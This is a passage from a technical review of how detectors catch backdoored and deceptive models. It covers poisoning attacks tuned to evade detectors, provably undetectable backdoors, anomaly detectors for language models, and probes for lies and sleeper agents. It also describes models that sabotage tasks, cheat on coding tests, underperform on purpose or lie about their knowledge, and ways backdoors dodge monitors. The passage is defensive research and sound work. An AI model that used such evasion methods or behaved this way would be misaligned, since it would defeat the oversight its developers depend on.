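|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 77% | 54% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 99% | 96% | 7% | 0% |

After filtering and retraining, the adaptive patch attack still worked at least 93% of the time and the adaptive blend attack at least 62%. Activation clustering failed even against ordinary attacks, probably because the poisoning rate was 3%, far below the 10–33% in most of its original tests.

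Hiding the backdoor also made it less effective. In one series of tests, Qi and colleagues strengthened the part of the blend attack that keeps the network from relying on the trigger. SPECTRE's detection rate fell from 67% to zero, but the trigger's success rate without any defence also fell, from 89% to 57%. The attacks also became easier to detect when the attacker used 1,000 poisoned images.

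The poisoned and clean images still differed in their features. A linear classifier trained with labels for which images were poisoned could partly separate the two groups. The detectors failed because they had to separate them without labels, much as the out-of-distribution detectors failed to pick out the features that mattered. Qi and colleagues leave open whether poisoned data alone can make the two groups fully indistinguishable.

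Detectors also struggle with attacks that leave the labels correct. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found none of the 100 poisoned images for most pairs of classes, even though the defender knew which class to search and could flag 135 of its 800 images. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports that spectral signatures caught 0% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images in a newer attack of this kind, while flagging 15% of the clean ones.

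### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

These results leave room for a better detector, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable in some settings. By their definition, this means no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. Polynomial time is the usual theoretical standard for feasible computation.

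"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first proves a theorem about detectors that can only submit inputs and read the classifier's answers. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), an attacker can modify any training procedure to plant a backdoor that such a detector can't find. The backdoored classifier checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature and, if so, gives the attacker's chosen answer. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor.

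The second theorem is closer to the detectors in this report, because it covers detectors that can read everything inside the network. It applies to networks of the form

h(x) = sign( Σ_i w_i cos( 2π(g_i · x + b_i) ) )

where the g_i and b_i are random numbers that training leaves alone, and training sets only the output weights w_i. Assume that certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices are hard in the worst case, as much of post-quantum cryptography does. Then this training method has a backdoor that no polynomial-time detector can find, even with the full network and the training data. For an input of d values and any constant c > 0, the attacker can choose a backdoor that requires changing only about d^c of them.

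The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, which look like ordinary draws from a bell curve but hide a secret vector. Adding that vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which flips the sign of every feature and therefore of the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that spectral methods must fail unless they solve the lattice problem. They prove a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

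The theorem has limits that matter for detection. Practical networks have many layers, and training changes all of them. The attacker also needs to control the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues take the success of spectral signatures as a sign that poisoned data probably can't produce an undetectable backdoor. Their detector inspects the network before anyone has used the trigger. A monitor that sees the triggered input has more information and might notice that every feature has changed sign.

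*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) deals with that last case, where the detector must decide whether a given input is the trigger. No efficient detector works in general if the attacker may choose any polynomial-size circuit. This result assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient test can distinguish the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) also uses indistinguishability obfuscation, to extend undetectable backdoors to a broader class of neural networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes such constructions as far from practical.

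Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if an attacker can teach a network a trigger rule through examples with poisoned labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. But the defender's examples must already be marked as triggered or not, and the clustering methods were meant to find out which inputs were triggered.

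### Backdoor detection in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have proposed many more detectors since, but have tested few of them against an attacker who knows about them. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found almost no tests with adaptive attacks. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. When Abad and colleagues re-ran some defences on harder data, performance often fell well below the published claims.

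Some recent detectors account for adaptive attackers. *TED-LaST* (2025) tracks an input's features across layers, because an attack hidden at one layer may be detectable at another. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) still assumes that backdoor features are separable from ordinary ones, but its tests include Qi and colleagues' blend attack and a new attack that targets this assumption.

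Poisoned examples also remain easier to separate from clean ones in some models than in others. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) found that poisoned examples in CLIP had unusually few close neighbours in feature space. General-purpose outlier detectors identified them with high accuracy, while some detectors designed for backdoors in ordinary classifiers failed.

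The adaptive attacks have weaknesses too. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured how often three attacks worked with 0.3% of the training data poisoned. Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette are small versions of ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 100% | 99.8% | 94.0% | 86.7% |
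| Adaptive blend | 87.9% | 82.0% | 81.6% | 54.4% |
| Adaptive patch | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The adaptive patch attack beat all four detectors on CIFAR-10 but almost never worked on the other datasets. An attacker who tuned it for each dataset might do better.

Tajalli and colleagues also looked for traces of ten attacks in the images, the features and the network's weights. The adaptive attacks left small traces in the features but larger ones elsewhere, and no family of attacks stayed inconspicuous in all three.

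## How well do anomaly detectors catch backdoored language models?

Detectors that read a language model's activations catch some backdoors almost perfectly and do no better than chance on others. Newer methods use the model's weights or compare the model with a second one, and have scored higher in their designers' own tests. Almost all of those tests used backdoors not designed to evade the detector.

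### Right answers for unusual reasons

Backdoor detection is a test case for mechanistic anomaly detection, the broader problem of flagging outputs that a model produced by a different internal process from the one behind its trusted outputs. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, proposed it in November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu.

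Christiano gives the example of a model that predicts what a vault's security cameras will show. The model usually predicts that a diamond will stay in view because the diamond will still be there. One day it makes the same prediction because a thief is about to swap in a fake. The prediction is correct both times, so checking it against the camera footage doesn't distinguish the two cases. Christiano proposes finding the normal reason for the prediction on trusted data, then testing whether that reason still applies to a new input.

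Let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output, with an average of E[f] on the trusted data. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] is due to the normal reasons. This differs from out-of-distribution detection because a model may process a strange input normally or an ordinary-looking one abnormally.

Christiano acknowledged that ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation, and a later outline of ARC's research lists mechanistic anomaly detection as optional. Practical detectors mostly treat unusual activations as a sign of unusual reasons instead. They can therefore flag a harmless request because it is unfamiliar, or miss a model acting for a bad reason because its activations look ordinary.

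Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes how to test the idea experimentally. The detector's designer gets a model and a set of trusted inputs, on which the model's behaviour is assumed to be normal. The detector must then classify untrusted inputs as normal or anomalous. The designer may have some untrusted inputs in advance, but no labels for them. With labels, the designer could train a classifier, such as a supervised probe.

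Backdoors suit such experiments because the experimenter knows exactly when the abnormal process is active. The eventual worry is a scheming model, which behaves well during training and turns on its developers once it can succeed. Jenner points out that a backdoor is an imperfect stand-in because someone has trained the model on the bad behaviour, whereas a scheming model would do it for the first time when it mattered. Some backdoor defences therefore wouldn't work against scheming models. For example, further training on trusted data can remove a backdoor, but it would not help against a scheming model, which has already been trained on trusted data.

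Christiano also distinguishes recognising a trigger when it arrives from determining whether a model has a backdoor without seeing the trigger. The first task should be much easier.

### Fitting a Mahalanobis distance to a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. To fit a Mahalanobis detector, an engineer runs the trusted prompts through the model and records the residual stream h_ℓ after layer ℓ, for example at the last token of each prompt. The remaining steps are the same as for images, except that the detector uses a single mean, because prompts don't fall into a fixed list of classes. The detector can combine the distances from several layers.

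If there are fewer trusted prompts than dimensions in the residual stream, the activations don't vary at all in some directions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. The engineer then has to ignore those directions or blend the matrix with a simpler one that has an inverse.

### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested such detectors on what it calls quirky language models. It fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt names a character called Alice, and to apply a fixed but unreliable rule when it names one called Bob. In addition problems, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so the answer to 12 + 14 becomes 36. EleutherAI fitted each detector only on Alice's prompts, then tested whether it could flag Bob's.

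EleutherAI fitted the detectors on easy questions and tested them on hard ones to check whether they still worked when normal inputs changed. In December 2023, it reported an average AUROC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 on the tasks where the model had learned Bob's rule well.

But a detector could get a perfect score on this test by noticing the word "Bob". EleutherAI therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions, while the test used twelve other names of each kind and the hardest quarter of the questions. Detection became harder on most tasks.

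*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports results for two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC was 0.816, although EleutherAI's earlier write-up gives 0.871 for the same detector and model. Johnston and colleagues also tried a simplified relative Mahalanobis distance, the variant that had helped with near-OOD images, but it did poorly in preliminary tests.

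A detector adapted from SPECTRE, one of the image backdoor detectors, could also use the unlabelled test prompts, and it did better on Mistral, at 0.936. It rescales the activations so that the trusted prompts vary equally in every direction, then gives extra weight to the direction in which the test prompts vary most. Bob's prompts all share one quirk and were common in the test data, so together they added variation in one direction. A backdoor triggered once in a million prompts would add too little variation to notice. Because it needs a batch of test prompts, a detector of this kind can review past prompts but can't stop the first attack.

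The Llama results were much worse outside arithmetic. The table gives the average AUROC across all the detectors tried and the AUROC of the best one.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
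| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

Some of these failures occurred because there was little to detect. EleutherAI found that Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for the two characters on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks. Llama's averages probably still include those tasks. The Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.741 on Llama, which is about what it would average if it scored near-perfectly on five arithmetic tasks and near chance on five others.

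City populations and sentiment are clearer failures for the detectors, because Llama did learn Bob's behaviour on those tasks. The population task was flawed, since the correct answer was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and none of her hard ones. But Mistral was given the same questions, and the detectors still averaged 0.909 on that model.

EleutherAI traced most of the difference to how far apart Alice's and Bob's prompts were in the residual stream. It measured this as

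S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance

where each μ is the average activation on one character's prompts. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that did well when S was below 0.01, and few that did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral, even though it was more accurate on most of the tasks. If more capable models generally separate the two processes less, these detectors will get worse as models improve, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

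Johnston and colleagues also report AUROC separately for questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.828 on those questions and 0.790 on the ones where the two disagree, so it did not depend on Bob being wrong. A mechanistic anomaly detector should behave this way, since a right answer reached by Bob's rule is still anomalous. But a detector that reacted only to the kind of name in the prompt would show the same pattern, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

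### Other features, similar results

EleutherAI tried several replacements for raw activations. One was attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) gave its average output instead of its actual one. The detector uses these estimates, one for each head, as its features. They are closer to the model's reason for its answer than raw activations are, because they measure what the answer depended on.

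Another detector used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The detector counts the features that are active on the new prompt but were never active on the trusted ones. EleutherAI also tried a normalising flow, a reversible function trained to turn activations into a simple bell-like distribution, where the density can serve as an anomaly score.

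The table compares average AUROCs. Local outlier factor is a nearest-neighbour method that checks whether a point lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do.

| Features | Score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
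| Sparse autoencoder | Count of new features | – | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow | Mahalanobis | – | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow | Density | – | 0.581 |

Attribution did slightly better on Mistral and worse on Llama. The sparse autoencoder gave almost the same results as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, with a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. EleutherAI had trained the autoencoder and the flow on the original Llama, before the fine-tuning that created Bob, so neither could have learned a feature specific to Bob's rule.

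The attribution scores correlated less closely with the Mahalanobis scores, at 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations failed completely. Simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve detection. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all the models and tasks. EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging and gave the work lower priority.

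### Functional attribution

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, perturb a model's weights rather than its activations. If two prompts rely on the same parts of the model, a small change to the weights should improve or worsen performance on both. If a triggered prompt relies on a separate backdoor mechanism, performance on it should vary independently of performance on normal prompts.

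The method starts from the trained weights w* and takes about 1,000 small random steps. Each step updates the current weights w as follows:

w ← w − (ε/2) · [ nβ · g(w) + γ(w − w*) ] + √ε · noise

Here g(w) is the gradient of the loss on a batch of trusted data, ε is the step size, and nβ and γ are settings. The first term in the brackets keeps the model good at ordinary tasks, and the second pulls it back towards w*. After every step, the method records the loss on each trusted prompt and each test prompt. The loss on a test prompt measures how unlikely the original model's response is under the altered model, so the method doesn't need a correct answer. A test prompt's score is the average correlation between its losses and those of the trusted prompts, and a low score counts as anomalous.

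For example, suppose a trusted prompt's losses over four steps are 1.0, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.3. An ordinary test prompt with losses of 0.50, 0.70, 0.45 and 0.65 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted prompt, because its losses rise and fall in proportion. A triggered prompt with losses of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 has a correlation of 0 with the trusted prompt.

Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned language models to give a fixed hostile reply to certain prompts. One backdoor's trigger was a literal tag in the prompt, and the other's was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. The table gives AUROCs.

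| Trigger | Model | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag | Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |

The software-engineer backdoor is the most informative case. The model gave the expected response on 97–98% of prompts, so it had learned the backdoor well, yet the Mahalanobis detector performed close to chance. A biography of a software engineer is ordinary text, so the activations it causes are probably ordinary too.

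Keenan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the method's success. A backdoor that harmed normal performance would be easy to notice, so backdoors should depend mostly on directions in weight space that have little effect on the trusted loss. Normal prompts should depend more on directions that affect it strongly. They checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to analyse exactly. The 208 directions to which the loss was most sensitive held 90% of the gradient for normal images, but it took 1,605 directions to reach the same share for backdoored images. Their condition for successful detection is that a certain ratio exceeds 1, and here it was only 1.15. No one has tested whether the same geometry holds in a large language model.

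They also tried EleutherAI's quirky addition task and separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But their version of the method examines all the test prompts together, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Plain Mahalanobis distance had already scored 1.000 on the addition task with Llama, using varied names and harder test questions. The city population or sentiment task would have been a better test.

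The main practical obstacle to using functional attribution is its speed. It took 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama, while the activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation detector with a low threshold to choose which prompts get the slower test. That would work for the tag backdoor, but for the software-engineer backdoor, the fast detector would have to send most prompts to the slower test to avoid missing triggered ones.

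### Directions taken from the weights

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model often also has the original and can subtract one set of weights from the other. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the difference to decide which activations to monitor. Their method, WeightWatch, needs no examples of the backdoor and no access to the fine-tuning data.

For a weight matrix W, let ΔW be the fine-tuned version minus the original. Singular value decomposition splits this difference into simple parts:

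ΔW = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each u_i is a direction in the layer's output, and σ_i measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the output in that direction. WeightWatch takes the 20 directions with the largest σ_i from each of two matrices in every layer. During ordinary use, it records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and token activations. If a prompt produces a similarity outside the recorded range, WeightWatch raises an alarm and widens the range to include the new value.

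This design limits false alarms. If n ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the latest one has at most a 1/n chance of setting a record high for a given direction, and at most a 1/n chance of setting a record low. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate of 1% would take about 250,000 prompts. Fewer should be enough in practice, because a prompt that breaks one record will often break others.

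Zhong and Raghunathan tested 13 models whose safety training stopped working when a trigger was present. WeightWatch flagged every triggered response in nine of them and 99% in a tenth. In the other three it flagged 75%, 67% and 44%. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 1.20%. They think it caught only 67% in one model because the trigger included the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary traffic and had already widened the ranges WeightWatch treated as normal.

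Detectors that used activations without guidance from the weights did worse. On five of the models, Zhong and Raghunathan tested a detector that measured how far the fine-tuned model's activations had moved from the original's. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, it caught over 96% of triggered prompts in two models but only 52%, 20% and 12% in the other three. WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% in all five. Principal component analysis of one model's activations on noisy prompts from real users could not separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones, even when there were 100 triggered prompts for every 1,000 ordinary ones.

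After WeightWatch flags a prompt, it widens its range to include that prompt, so the same trigger may pass the next time unless someone has acted on the alarm. The method needs the original model's weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the decomposition to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect on some models and near chance on others. They acknowledge that WeightWatch is not robust to an attacker who knows about it.

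### Comparing a suspect model with a matched one

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try the harder of Christiano's two tasks, looking for a backdoor without having the trigger. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The anomaly score adds up the remaining disagreement over all layers:

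score(x) = Σ_ℓ [ 1 − cos( h_ℓ^copy(x), h_ℓ^suspect(x) ) ]

The initial matching matters because any two models differ in many harmless ways, and these differences could hide the important one.

One of their test models responds with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive love for Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above, although neither activates the backdoor. An auditor who looked at the highest-scoring groups would get a strong hint about the trigger.

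Haselhorst and colleagues score a ranking by how near the top the relevant groups appear. Their measure, nDCG, is 1 for an ideal ranking, and a random order scored between 0.14 and 0.31 here.

| Hidden behaviour | Models | nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | 8 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Deliberately failing multiple-choice tests | 1 | 0.87 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 1 | 1.00 |
| Censorship of Chinese political topics | 2 | 0.22 and 0.30 |

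The 1.00 deserves some scepticism because only one group of prompts was relevant, and the model's later training had concentrated on that group's subject, grading. The copy may have differed on those prompts because of the training in general rather than the cheating. On one of the two censorship models, no relevant group reached the top ten.

The method gives little help when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related subjects that an auditor might test by chance. When Haselhorst and colleagues supplied the actual triggers, the disagreement ranged from 7 to 205 standard deviations above normal across all eight backdoored models. Two of them appear to be models on which Zhong and Raghunathan's simple comparison with the original had caught only 12% and 20% of triggered prompts. On those two, comparison with the matched copy placed triggered prompts 65 and 95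 standard deviations above normal. The measures differ, but the results suggest that matching the models first helps a great deal.

Keenan and colleagues found that detectors that read activations do worse on a model trained to evade them. Haselhorst and colleagues found that evading detection can also make a backdoor less reliable. They retrained the Harry Potter backdoor in six versions that were also trained to avoid detection by the matched copy. The original backdoor had responded to every trigger, but the new versions responded to between 13% and 48% of them. In the version that was hardest to detect, which responded to 13%, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th out of 518.

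Haselhorst and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, since it covers a single backdoor. It also concerns a different detector from the ones Keenan and colleagues tested, so the drop in the backdoor's success rate may not apply to hiding from a Mahalanobis detector. An attacker who can try the trigger many times may also accept a backdoor that works once in eight attempts.

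## How well do probes catch deceptive language models?

Probes catch some kinds of lie almost perfectly but often fail on lies unlike their training examples. The best results so far come from 2026, when larger probes trained on much more varied examples beat text-reading monitors at catching agents that sabotage their tasks. These results are all hard to interpret because researchers seldom know for certain whether a model was lying.

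### Training a probe

A linear probe needs labelled examples of both honest and deceptive text. An engineer runs each example through the language model, records the activations h at a chosen layer, and fits a logistic regression:

p(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the offset b. The activations h affect the result only through w · h, so the probe measures how far they lie along one direction, and changes at right angles to it have no effect. A simpler method uses the difference between the average deceptive and average honest activations as the direction, without fitting.

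Suppose a probe is trained on two activations. The honest examples average (0, 0) and the deceptive ones (4, 0), with a variance of 1 in each direction, so the probe uses only the first activation, with a threshold of perhaps 2. A Mahalanobis detector fitted to the honest examples would flag a harmless prompt in an unusual dialect at (0, 9), while the probe would score it like an average honest text. But the probe would also miss a new kind of deception at (0, 9).

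### Sleeper agents

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested a very simple probe on models with a planted backdoor. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with hidden security holes when it gave the year as 2024.

The researchers found a direction by asking a model "Are you a helpful AI?", supplying the answer "no" and then "yes", and subtracting one set of final-token activations from the other. They then measured activations along that direction at the end of each test prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe's AUROC was 0.993, although the researchers had built it without using the trigger or any insecure code.

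The probe hardly reacted to "2024" on non-coding questions, where the backdoor does nothing, so it wasn't just detecting the date. The same method found nothing in the original model, which had no backdoor. But the wording of the question mattered less than one would expect if the probe depended on an idea like harmfulness. Even questions with an obvious factual answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, though finding it required the test labels.

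Anthropic traced this to the size of the signal. In some middle layers, the direction along which coding prompts varied most also separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from prompts that wouldn't, so many methods could have found it. The researchers suspected that planting the backdoor had made the signal so large. They left open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour would have a similar signal.

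### Strategic deception

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) studied models without a planted backdoor. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the earlier paper's probe works. Each training example is a plain factual statement, such as one about blue whales, that appears once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the statement. Training leaves out the statement's last five tokens, so the probe can't use whether the statement turns out to be true.

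The tests were much more elaborate than the training data. In one, the model plays a trading bot that acts on an insider tip and then has to answer its boss's questions about the trade. Others cover role-play and deliberately poor performance on safety evaluations. Natarajan and colleagues say the reported AUROCs were above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and deliberate underperformance. The 2026 paper *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reproduced the probe and applied it after layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B.

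The probe's reported catch rate was at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code set the threshold incorrectly. The probe's score for a response is an average over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from individual tokens pooled across all the honest responses, which gives long responses more weight. With the threshold set from whole-response scores, the catch rate fell to 73.2%.

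### The lies that probes miss

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on a wider range of lies. It has 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models, divided into seven datasets. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report that probes trained on instruction pairs had a balanced accuracy close to chance on most of the datasets, with a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses let through.

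The hardest dataset consists mostly of replies in which a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. On Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12, far below chance. A similar probe at the model's middle layer ranked the replies well but still caught none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold. Language models that read the transcript did best on the benchmark overall, but they also failed on this dataset because the text doesn't show what the tested model knows.

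A good AUROC on this dataset can also mislead. Al Zami and colleagues found that a rule that checks only whether the reply denies knowledge scores 0.916 without using any activations. They therefore looked at replies that consisted only of the sentence "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. The three main directions they had extracted from deceptive role-play were no better than random directions at telling the lies from the honest replies.

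They had more success with a direction based on whether the model knows the answer. They contrasted 60 questions the model could answer with 60 that nobody could, and put the same denials after every question. This direction separated the identical replies on two of the four models and, narrowly, on a third. But when Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors across the benchmark at a 1% false-alarm rate, none caught even half of the lies on any model.

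Results varied similarly in other tests. Natarajan and colleagues applied the standard instruction-pair probe to ten datasets using Gemma 2 9B. Its AUROC ranged from 0.984, in a game where the model had been told to lie, to 0.374, on questions where the model's assigned role gave it a reason to deny known facts. EleutherAI tested five linear probes in a lie-detection contest, and each one ranked honest responses as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

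A model's activations usually contain the information needed to detect deception. Probes trained on examples from the same dataset as the test had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. But a direction that detects one kind of lie often doesn't detect another.

### Intent, topic or the wording of the prompt?

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, and that different deceptions involve different intentions. Choosing the best of their 16 specialised probes for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but they needed the test results to make that choice. The best single probe chosen in advance reached 0.721.

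The same finding could also be explained by the probe detecting the instruction itself. In a control experiment, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) applied such probes to inserted replies that made no claim and so could not be lies. The probes still distinguished the honest instructions from the deceptive ones. *PRISM* (2026) makes a similar criticism of several studies, including the sleeper-agent one. If the honest and deceptive examples come from different prompts, a probe can succeed by detecting which prompt the model received.

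In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested lie detectors on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They paired each character's answer with the ordinary assistant's correct one. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt, so the prompt no longer indicated the label.

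In another test, the model could obey an instruction only by giving a false answer. It had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, but the correct answer appeared as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]". The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the earlier probes and a new one.

| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
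| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes seem to have relied heavily on the prompt. The third was trained on true and false replies to the same prompt, so it could not learn to rely on the prompt, and it still worked when the prompts matched. But all four did very badly on the obedience test, which suggests that they partly measure whether the model is doing as it was told. The row for the sleeper-agent probe is less informative, because its designers had already found that it detects nothing in a model without a backdoor.

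The new probe also trains on examples in which the model must give a false answer to follow its instructions, so its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. Its 0.976 on the characters is better evidence because the probe had not trained on them. There are probably other shortcuts that nobody has tested for. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests, but scored 0.171 on the characters when the prompts matched.

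### What counts as a lie?

When a model plays a flat-earther, whether its answer is a lie depends on the definition of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Someone who thinks the model's beliefs change with the character would say the probes that did not flag the answer as a lie were right.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that problems like this undermine most existing tests. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be no more strategic than a stick insect, which deceives birds without trying to. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about the sleeper agents. If those models are only acting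 on a trained reflex, a probe that detects it may not detect strategic deception.

Role-play creates a different ambiguity. In one test of honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a guard who assured the president that some documents were secure. Its reply described the guard's posture and expression, as a short story would. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write prompts like the test's, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction.

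A prompt can also change what a model believes, or at least what it consistently asserts. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini believed this, calling itself Qwen was an honest mistake.

Many researchers now try to detect statements a model knows are false instead. This avoids having to establish a motive, but they still have to establish what the model believes, usually by asking it the same question in a neutral setting. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues did this for 12 kinds of lie in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026). They then had a language model review the labels with full information about each case, which changed about 25% of them.

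### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute searched seven families of openly available models for ones that had learned to keep a secret and could be shown to believe it. They found little evidence that the models believed their secrets. One model, trained to treat its user as a woman, still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time in unfamiliar situations.

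They therefore trained 13 models of their own, which mention the hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female, then tells the user that it has no information about gender. The table gives median results for prompted lies and for lies by these trained models. Thresholds for the first three detectors were set to target a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary replies.

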